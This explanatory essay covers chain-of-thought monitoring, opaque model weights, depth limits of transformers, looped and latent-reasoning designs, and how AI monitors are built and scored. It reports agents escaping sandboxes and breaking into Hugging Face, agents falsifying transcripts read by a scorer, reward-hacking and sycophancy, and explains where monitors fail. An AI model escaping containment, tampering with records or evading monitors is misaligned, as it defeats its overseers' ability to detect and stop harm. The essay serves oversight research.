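# How readable reasoning and opaque weights affect the prospects for AI oversight

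## What can be read in a reasoning model and what cannot

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps in ordinary language before it gives an answer or takes an action. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or CoT. People and other AI models can read it. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A developer can look at any of these numbers, but nobody can yet work out from them what the model has learned, what goals it has or what it will do next.

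Both facts affect oversight, which is people's ability, with the help of tools, to tell what an AI system is doing and why, and to intervene. Oversight matters more now that companies run models as agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own. Agents browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an overview from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

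### One sum, answered two ways

Suppose someone asks a model for 36+59. The model splits the question into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks, and looks up a list of several thousand numbers for each one. The lists go through a stack of layers, typically dozens. In each layer the model mixes in information from earlier tokens, multiplies the result by tables of weights and adds the outcome to the list it started from. The numbers in these lists, called activations, differ from one question to the next, while the weights stay the same. After the last layer the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a single token.

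If the model has to answer 36 + 59 at once, "95" comes directly from a forward pass. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examines this sum and describes two parallel paths through the network. One path computes the rough size of the answer and the other its exact last digit. Combining "somewhere in the nineties" with "ends in 5" gives 95, which is a different method from the one children learn in school.

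If the model writes out its steps before answering an addition problem, it produces something like "6 plus 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry 1", one token at a time. The software that runs the model appends each new token to the input, and the next forward pass begins from the longer text. When the model reaches the tens column, it can read the carried 1 from the input instead of working it out again. The weights are the same and each pass is no deeper, but the model has had more passes and has stored an intermediate result outside the network. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem, because a single step of computation takes a model only so far and the notes let it go further.

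The model can compute 36+59 without writing out the steps, so the written steps are hard to use as evidence of how it got the answer. They may have produced the 95, or the two hidden paths may have produced it while the written steps had no effect, and the text would look the same in both cases. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide.

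### Where the weights come from

The model developed those two paths during training, without anyone programming them. Developers start with random weights and have the model predict text one token at a time. At each position, the training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1, and large if it was close to 0. The program then works out which direction of change in each weight would have made the penalty smaller, and moves all the weights slightly that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Some of the text contains sums, and weights that happen to add correctly get smaller penalties on those passages, so the small changes gradually build up machinery for adding. The penalty depends only on the model's predictions, not on how the machinery produces them.

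Reasoning models go through a further stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as maths problems or programming exercises, a grader scores the results, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable. In the simplest version, the grader scores only the result, not the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that training then affects the written reasoning much as it affects activations, since both change only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training would punish in the answer, such as an intention to cheat.

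Ordinary software is much easier to inspect than a model's weights. In an addition routine, a programmer writes a line that carries a one whenever a column comes to more than nine, and a colleague can find that line, understand it, test it and correct it. A file of weights contains tables of decimals and no line for carrying. It has no separate table for arithmetic either, because networks pack many concepts into the same numbers, which researchers call superposition. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist at OpenAI, writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed". He likens the study of these systems to neuroscience, which can explain small mechanisms but cannot fully describe how the brain works as a whole. Anthropic similarly writes that its models' strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Its researchers did recover the two paths for 36+59, but they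 needed special tools, and in 2025 it took them a few hours to understand what those tools showed, even for prompts of only tens of words.

### How models came to reason in words

People in the field had not expected this readable text. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher and the first author of the 2025 paper, says that about a decade earlier researchers pictured capable agents as black-box networks that would reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, meaning in long lists of numbers. People would have been able to watch what such an agent did but not see its goals or plans. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, fitted this picture because it chose moves and estimated its chances of winning without giving reasons.

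Work published in 2021 and 2022 showed that language models did better on hard questions when prompted to write out their steps before answering. At this stage, the steps came from prompting, and training had shaped them, like any other output, to look helpful and harmless. Korbak and colleagues consider them less trustworthy for that reason.

The next step was to train models to reason at length. Pachocki says OpenAI got its first convincing results in mid-2023, in an internal project called RLSlow. The company released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, and other developers soon followed. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users. According to Pachocki, the main reason was that if customers could read it, the company would eventually have to train the model to make it presentable, and it would then reveal less about what the model was doing. A secondary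 reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

Developers wanted models to reason in text because it made them more capable. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls the safety benefit accidental, and Korbak says the field was lucky. Models reason in recognisable language because they first learned from human text, but rewarding correct results does not by itself require them to keep doing so. "Neuralese" is the informal name for the alternative, in which a model does its extended reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot reliably understand.

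### Aligned, monitorable, faithful, legible

Pachocki describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the system tries to accomplish the goal that people set for it, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to broad principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or the situation is unfamiliar. Oversight is a separate matter, because how well a model is aligned does not determine how easily people can oversee it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties. The broader definition also includes the power to act on what people detect.

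A monitor is a person or, more often, another AI model that reads a system's reasoning, actions or activations and flags suspected misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property from the available evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) quotes a similar definition, the degree to which "we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions". These definitions don't specify the monitor, and the choice of monitor can matter a great deal. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three AI judges grade security analyses written by a reasoning model. The judges were also given the code, the full reasoning and the reference answers. In one case the model had claimed that null characters in a piece of text would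 make a program write past the end of its memory. All three judges accepted this, but two human reviewers correctly rejected it because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Despite having all the evidence, the jury matched the human three-way grading in only 42% of 59 cases, whereas always giving the most common grade would have matched it in 53%.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought describes the factors that produced the answer. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require comparing the text with a complete reading of the model's internal computation. Legibility requires only that a reader can understand the text, whether or not it is faithful. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 was legible but wrong about how the model had reached 95.

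Legibility is also the easiest of these to score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI rater to grade the reasoning of five models on hard problems the models had solved. Average legibility ranged from 97% to nearly 100%. The rater also graded coverage, which is whether the text contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer, and those averages ranged from 95% to 99%. These were 2025 models working under ordinary conditions and not trying to hide anything. The paper notes that the scores are no substitute for tests against a model that tries to evade its monitors.

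What can be read also depends on access. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw reasoning from a provider's summary of it, and both from the explanation shown to the user. A summary can omit the hesitations and changes of mind that a monitor would want to see, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Often only the developer and the outsiders it approves can read the raw text.

### Three uses of readable reasoning

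The most urgent use is to stop an action in progress. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes using monitors to block an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach, and reports that language models now commonly do this monitoring by reviewing the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. The chain of thought can give warning when the actions don't, because a model may write down a plan before it takes the first visibly harmful step.

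In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the breach, which states that the company's current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring was not running at the time. Because OpenAI's claim is about what would have happened, it shows what the company expects of the method but doesn't demonstrate that the method works.

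The same incident shows the second use, finding out afterwards what happened and why. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to the news outlet Semafor, the material consisted of roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. With only a log of the agents' actions, an investigator would have had to guess why the agents took them.

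However, the agents could tamper with the record. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and looked into ways of altering them. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. Henry adds that the report contains no analysis of the main model's activations, and that METR could not even question that model.

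Developers and outside testers also read reasoning to judge a model's aims before release. They put the model in situations that might tempt it to cheat or deceive, and check both whether it behaves well and why. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good aims if the reasoning mentions that this is probably a test. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues consider the chain of thought some of the most compelling evidence for persuading decision-makers that they need to act.

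These uses require different things of the text. To stop an action, a monitor needs to catch one clear sign in time, and it can miss the rest of the reasoning without much loss. An investigator can take weeks but needs a record that nobody has altered. Judging a model's aims before release is the most demanding use, because it relies on the absence of bad signs. Clean reasoning is evidence of good aims only to the extent that bad aims would have shown up in what the model wrote.

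### The question

Readable reasoning seems at first to improve the prospects for oversight, while opaque weights seem to worsen them. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, presents readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity to stop treating advanced AI as a "black box". On this view, people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning even though its weights are opaque.

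A reasoning model's chain of thought is readable, but every token in it is computed from weights that nobody can read, and training that changes those weights may also change what the model writes about itself. If a task is too long for the model to do internally, some of the real work has to appear in the text, and a reader can learn a good deal from it without understanding the weights. But if the model can do the work internally and write something else, the chain of thought is one more output that someone has to check. Which of these holds may depend on the task, the model's design and its training, all of which are changing. OpenAI's researchers concluded in November 2026 that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The question is whether readable reasoning and unreadable weights together make it more or less likely that people will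 align these systems, and what evidence would settle it.

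## How much of a model's thinking has to be written down

A model has to write down some of its reasoning when a task needs more consecutive steps than it can perform in one forward pass. This limit comes from how information moves through a transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. It applies however the model was trained, and understanding why doesn't require understanding the weights. This makes it the strongest reason to expect models to rely on their written reasoning, although designers can change the limit.

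### Up through the layers, back through the text

The model's computation can be thought of as a grid, with one column for each token, in reading order, and one row for each layer. The model computes each square from the results one layer below, for that token and every earlier one. Information can therefore move rightwards as it goes up, but it never moves down. For example, a result that first appears in layer 30 can feed layer 31 of any later token, but not layer 5 of any token.

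At the top of each column, the model picks a token, which the software puts in at the bottom of the next column. Korbak and colleagues point out that this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. If each step of a calculation depends on the result of the step before, the calculation moves up through the layers, and when it runs out of layers it can continue only by passing through a written token.

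Suppose, for example, that a model can fit 20 dependent steps into one pass, and a problem takes 200. The model then needs at least 10 passes, which produce nine tokens of working and one for the answer. If its designers double the depth, each pass fits 40 steps and the minimum falls to five passes. A model ten times as deep would need no written working at all. The amount of working a model must write therefore depends on the task and shrinks as the network gets deeper.

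The nine tokens are only perhaps half a sentence. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each one can carry at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17), while the lists inside the network hold thousands of numbers. The model can also use its internal results for earlier tokens, as long as it does so from a higher layer, so the text need not contain everything the model is using. Real models write far more than the minimum, but the depth argument doesn't guarantee that they will keep doing so.

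### What intermediate tokens add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) made the argument exact in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They studied what a transformer can compute when the number of tokens it may write before answering depends on the length *n* of the input.

A model that writes down none of its reasoning can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of simple gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. The class includes adding two numbers, but almost certainly not tracking a long series of shuffles or working out whether a route connects two points in a large network. The proofs that it excludes these two problems assume that certain larger classes really are larger than TC⁰, which most experts believe but nobody has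 proved.

If the number of tokens a model writes grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n*, so that an input of 1,000 tokens gets about 10 tokens of working, the model gains little and still can't solve the route problem. If the number grows in proportion to *n*, the model can do any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could do by reading the input once, including following the shuffles. If it may grow as any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for "feasible". The researchers proved what longer working makes possible by having the transformer imitate a simple computer, with each new token recording one step. A later overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), finds that essentially all known results still put transformers without a chain of thought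 inside TC⁰.

These theorems describe the best transformer that could exist for a problem. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, instead study what happens when an already trained model loses its reasoning. They prove that, whatever the training method, replacing the chain of thought with anything that ignores its content, such as filler or a repeat of the question, reduces accuracy to the best score a shallow circuit could get on that task.

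To test the prediction, the researchers trained small transformers to follow shuffles of five objects. The models were right at every length tried when they wrote out their working, but fell to chance, one in 60, when they didn't. The researchers then took openly available reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and erased their reasoning on two sets of competition maths problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Putting the sentences in random order didn't reduce accuracy, but scrambling the tokens reduced it as much as erasing the reasoning did. The drop shows that these models relied on their text, but a different model might not have to, because nobody knows what a shallow circuit could score on those maths problems.

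A more awkward limit is that the theory concerns inputs that grow without end, while real tasks have a fixed size. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how much this matters. Tracking 200 shuffles in a row looks like 200 dependent steps, but a model can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and finish after eight rounds. The paper's construction needs four layers per round plus five more, so 37 layers are enough for 200 shuffles with nothing written down, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. Real networks trained on the task needed about 4.8 layers for each doubling of the length, close to the four in the construction.

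So the hypothetical 200-step problem needs ten passes only if its steps can't be done in parallel in this way. Some problems probably can't be parallelized like this, such as working out an arbitrary logic circuit's output from its wiring and inputs. For most tasks that matter to oversight, like planning a break-in or hiding a flaw in a program, nobody knows how many of the steps have to be done in sequence.

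### Reasoning that must be written and reasoning that merely tends to be

Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on this argument, but are careful not to overstate it. They give two reasons why bad intentions might show up in a chain of thought. The model may need to write down its reasoning to do the task, which they call necessity, or it may write it down out of habit even when it doesn't need to, which they call propensity.

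Written reasoning gives firmer assurance when a model needs it for a task, because the model can't drop the text without losing the ability. If the model writes its reasoning only out of habit, the habit can fade in training, or the model may override it after working out that somebody is reading. A harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is harmless if the task needs no written reasoning. The paper warns of "a false sense of safety" in such cases. It also says nobody knows how many of monitoring's early successes, in which models wrote things like "Let's hack", came from necessity and how many from habit.

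The depth argument implies that the model has to write something it can use, but doesn't guarantee that people will be able to read it. To argue that they will, Korbak and colleagues rely on the habits of language that models pick up from human text. A model could also write out the hard but innocent part of a task and keep a short, incriminating thought inside a single pass. Korbak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the worst harms take long reasoning, but they think it likely for harms that require planning ahead and avoiding detection.

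They expected reasoning to lose its readability in several ways. Much heavier reinforcement learning might pull the text away from ordinary language. Developers might train the chain of thought directly, to make it shorter or more presentable. Training the final answer to look good could also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. These would all change what a model writes, but the remaining danger on their list, new network designs, would remove the need to write reasoning down.

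### How much models can do without writing

The theory leaves the practical question open, so researchers have measured it. In *Think Fast* (June 2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues put together more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks and had models answer without any written reasoning. The questions range from arithmetic and competition maths to chess puzzles, programming and spotting sabotage by another AI. For each one they estimated how long a person would take. They then fitted a curve to the results, which can be written as

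*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's no-CoT time horizon is *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

The horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The researchers used results from models released between 2019 and April 2026 to forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. This implies that horizons would double roughly every year to year and a half between those dates.

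OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same group, ran it on 37 of the benchmarks and concluded that its horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The low end of that range already exceeds the forecast for 2028. The UK AI Security Institute got 30 minutes using only maths problems.

The range is wide because the test was too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, and the fitted curve was almost flat, so the point where it crosses 50% is very uncertain. At *b* = 0.28, making a task ten times as long only about halves the odds of success. The direct fit gave 2.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the set. To narrow the estimate, the group added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all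 of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When the group instead left out the benchmarks that Astra had mastered, the estimate was 9 minutes.

The group acknowledges that its assumption of total failure is a guess. It may be wrong, since Astra succeeds on about half of tasks that take two to four hours, according to the curve fitted to the real results. The assumption affects the 80% horizon much less. With or without the imaginary benchmarks, Astra is 80% reliable only on tasks that take a person a minute or a minute and a half.

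Direct comparisons are more reliable than the horizon estimates, because the two models' intervals overlap. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. The largest gains came on tasks that look serial. One test requires the model to follow a chain of lookups, each depending on the last. Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 got 63% right overall. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, the score without reasoning rose from 28% for GPT-5.5 to 92% for Astra, but on sudoku it rose only from 25% to 31%.

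The group also tried adding meaningless text to the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 up to some limit. With 500 numbers, Astra's score on competition maths rose from 77% to 89%. Filler adds columns to the grid but no layers, so it gives the model more room to work in parallel but no more depth. Some of what looks like long reasoning on maths problems must therefore be work that Astra can do in parallel. A time horizon combines parallel work and depth. It measures how much a model can do unseen, which is what matters for monitoring, but it doesn't count the dependent steps in a pass.

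### Designs that need fewer words

A developer who wants more computation per token can add more layers or run the same layers again. Running the same layers again is called recurrent depth, and a network that does this is a looped transformer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an openly available model from July 2026. The model passes its input through 22 blocks of layers, then passes the result through the same 22 blocks again, which gives it the depth of 44 blocks with the weights of 22. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs 48 blocks four times, for a depth of 192. Huginn, a research model from 2025, has two blocks at the start, two at the end and four in the middle that it can run up to 64 times, for a maximum depth of 260.

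Looping saves memory and may also save money. Raschka describes a September 2026 study that held compute per token and total size roughly equal, and estimated that looped models needed 7% to 18% less training compute to reach the same quality. Another study found that looping improved a model's multi-step maths but didn't let it store more facts, as one would expect from extra depth.

A looped transformer still writes tokens, and its loop starts again with each one. Continuous latent reasoning lets a model carry its work from one step to the next without writing any text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the best-known version, in which the model takes the whole list of numbers it has computed at the top of one column and feeds it in at the bottom of the next, instead of picking a token. The model could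 reason this way for thousands of steps and leave only lists of numbers to read. Of the designs researchers have tried, this comes closest to what people in the field call neuralese.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to compare such designs. They break a model's computation into elementary operations on two numbers at a time and look for the longest path that doesn't go through anything a person can read. The model's opaque serial depth is the length of that path in the shallowest reasonable circuit that does the same job. Adding up *D* numbers in pairs takes log₂ *D* rounds, so logarithms appear in the results. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest and at most 11,662 for the largest.

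The table gives approximate growth rates for a network with *L* layers, internal lists of length *D* and a text of *T* tokens. The rate for looped models follows *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026).

| Design | What carries results back to the bottom | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | A written token | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
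| Looped transformer, *r* loops | Internal numbers, within one token | *r* times the depth of one loop |
| Continuous latent reasoning, *k* steps | Internal numbers, at every step | *k* × *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Lasting memory made of internal numbers | Whatever the model has stored | No limit set by the network's size |

How much of a model's thinking has to be written down depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over many rounds. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if people can't read what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

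Sheffield and colleagues, at the safety organisation Redwood Research, count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material and nobody has since redesigned the model to use it for something else. Under this rule, a chain of thought that turns to gibberish during training still counts as readable. Because the rule ignores such changes, a developer can work out the depth from the design alone, before training begins. The depth measures how much room there is for unwritten reasoning, not whether the written part makes sense.

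By one count, no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly for years. Developers have instead added computation by having models write more. Latent reasoning would end that pattern at once, while looping might or might not end it. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, but developers can increase the number of loops much more easily than the number of layers.

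### The dispute over Astra

In the first days of September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* set off an argument about which path OpenAI had taken. According to Kahn's *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (2026), The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Other experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

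Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's flagship from 2023. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". In November, OpenAI studied the causes by examining how monitorability changes over a model's training and use.

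*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who welcomed the figure but was not reassured by it. He noted that it would also be true of a model with a "dial", set low for now, that OpenAI could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could get better results by running Astra with many more loops, perhaps after a little extra training. He also asked whether Astra's unwritten reasoning was a jump above the trend, and whether the new design would make it natural to add a lot of depth next time.

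Both men had signed the 2025 paper with Korbak. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki, by signing, had asked developers to evaluate and report this property. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who also signed the paper, objected to this style of reassurance. Specialists in circuit complexity had told him that a limit on depth is worth little unless it is very low, and he called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who signed it too, had earlier set a very different threshold of 100,000 serial operations without readable text, which by his count is about 250 passes of GPT-3. Because these experts disagree so widely, "within a factor of two" can sound either reassuring or irrelevant.

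Raschka thinks the concern about looping is misplaced. In an earlier note he explained that reusing layers adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't suppress the visible reasoning. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so needs fewer written steps, just as a well-prepared student uses less scrap paper in an exam. His example is two earlier OpenAI models. The smaller, GPT-5.6 Luna, uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to do equally well, but nobody calls Sol dangerously opaque for using fewer.

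This is a good answer to the claim that looping is uniquely to blame, but a weaker one to the worry about oversight. Raschka himself allows that with looping, more of the computation happens where nobody can read it, and if making a model bigger has the same effect, that is a reason to watch bigger models too. The reason a chain of thought is short also matters, and counting tokens doesn't reveal it. A monitor can do without the text that disappears when a model stops trying dead-end approaches, but might need the text that disappears when a model does the same reasoning silently.

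### What the public evidence can decide

The benchmark results show that Astra can do much more without writing down its reasoning than GPT-5.5 could, but they don't show why. Astra could be deeper, wider, or better trained, and the gain from filler text suggests that parallel computation plays some part.

OpenAI has not published the architecture. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which nearly confirms that the model uses looping. Raschka, writing after the release, still calls looping highly likely but unconfirmed, because Pachocki's sentence would also be true of a model with more ordinary layers. The number of loops is guesswork, though *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* suggests three or four.

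Outsiders can't check the claim about depth either, since OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's depth. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't compare Astra with the models just before it, which is the comparison that matters most. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and Pachocki's statement would still be true.

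That could be enough to explain the jump. Tests on open models for *Think Fast* suggested that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, taking GPT-5.5's from 3 minutes to about 19. This is close to the central estimates for Astra, but the match is weak evidence. The researchers had little confidence in the 1.3 figure, the 3 minutes could be off by a factor of ten or more, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The calculation shows that a modest change in depth *could* matter a great deal, not that it did in Astra's case. Sheffield and colleagues take a similar view of the lower monitorability that OpenAI reported at Astra's release. They say greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

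Greenblatt's question about the dial has no public answer. Published research is mildly reassuring, because larger looped models have tended to use fewer loops. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights, averaged 32 loops in training, while the largest looped model in the open literature, which has 20 billion weights, uses two. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop brought too little improvement to justify it. But all of these models are far smaller than frontier systems.

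To save memory, a looped model might process a new token's first loop using results stored from an earlier token's last loop. Information would then pass from later loops to earlier ones with no written token in between, and the number of loops per token would no longer limit the depth of reasoning over a long text. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing stored results between loops but dropped the idea because it made the model worse. OpenAI has not said how Astra handles this.

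The most informative experiment, which only OpenAI can do, would be to run Astra with different numbers of loops, if it has them, and measure how much it can do at each setting without writing down its reasoning. If that isn't done, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of some public model's. Outsiders could interpret that figure without learning how the secret model works.

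## What a monitor catches by reading the reasoning

Today's agents still write down a great deal of their reasoning, though models may come to do more of it silently. Companies already have other models read this text. What these monitors catch depends on the text, how rare misbehaviour is, and how people respond to alarms.

### From transcript to alarm

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually just a language model with a prompt. A program fills the prompt with a transcript of the agent's work and a question about it. The transcript may contain only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or all of these. According to the website LLMBase, the monitor that OpenAI described in March 2026 for its internal coding agents reads whole conversations, including the reasoning, the outputs and the tool calls (commands an agent sends to other programs).

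Developers give the monitor a list of the behaviour they want to find, because a vague question such as "Did the agent do anything wrong?" doesn't define what counts as wrong. The list in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident includes deception, cheating, taking data out of a system, getting around safeguards, and sabotage. The monitor then assigns the conversation a category and a severity level.

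Someone must also decide how serious or likely a problem must look before a person is alerted. If a monitor rates suspicion from 0 to 100, an alarm threshold of 50 will catch more misbehaviour than a threshold of 90, but it will also produce more false alarms. According to AINews, OpenAI's system is meant to limit how many conversations people must review while still alerting them quickly to real problems. These aims conflict unless the monitor is very accurate.

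OpenAI now aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something. The most severe alerts, such as those for an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. The person on duty can end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to shut tests down automatically when nobody answers the page.

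A monitor's timing matters as much as its accuracy. The monitor for coding agents reviewed each conversation within 30 minutes of its end. That is quick for a short coding session, but some agents work for days, and a review that starts when they finish can't prevent anything they did on the first day. To block an action, a monitor has to judge it before it happens. In one mode of OpenAI's coding product, Codex, a second model reviews each tool call that needs special permissions before it runs, then blocks it or asks the user. AINews reports that OpenAI eventually wants its internal monitor to block actions in real time too.

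### Scoring the monitors

To measure how well a monitor works, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. The largest attempt to build such cases is *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study presented in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Its 13 evaluations span 24 environments and come in three kinds.

- **Intervention tests** change one thing in the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. For example, researchers add a hint that a professor favours answer B. If the model now picks B much more often, the monitor should find signs of the hint in its reasoning.
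- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the routes to the answer, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** look for something that researchers can check in the output. For example, they give the model a programming task whose automatic checks no honest program should be able to pass. If the model's program passes, the model presumably cheated, and the monitor should have noticed.

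The study scores monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without the property that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two rates, and its name comes from their geometric mean, which is the square root of that product. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. One that flags 90% of cases with the property and 1% of cases without it scores 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891.

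Intervention tests need an extra step because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. Suppose the model answers B in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 24 of 30 runs with it. The hint then accounts for about 18 of those 24 answers, or (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 75%. Since nobody can tell which 18, the study gives the monitor a true positive rate of 100% if it flags at least 75% of the 24. This is generous, because some of the flagged runs could be ones where the model would have answered B without the hint.

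The tests don't require the reasoning to be complete. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought isn't fully faithful, because it leaves out part of the computation, but any monitor that can do basic multiplication can follow it.

### What the reasoning adds

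OpenAI found that monitors reading the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors reading only the actions and final output. An earlier OpenAI experiment on cheating in coding tasks had a similar result. Most of the leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". The clearest exception was on Scruples, a test of sycophancy (changing one's behaviour to please the user), where monitorability was very low. A good average can therefore hide a type of behaviour that monitors mostly miss.

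Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI also tried to get more reasoning from a model after it had answered, by asking follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The monitor then read both the original and the new chains of thought. This helped, especially when the model's original reasoning was brief. Reading only the reply to the follow-up question helped less, which suggests that a model's reasoning contains more admissions than its replies. A company can limit the extra compute by using this method only on runs that already look suspicious. The results are preliminary and cover only a few kinds of question.

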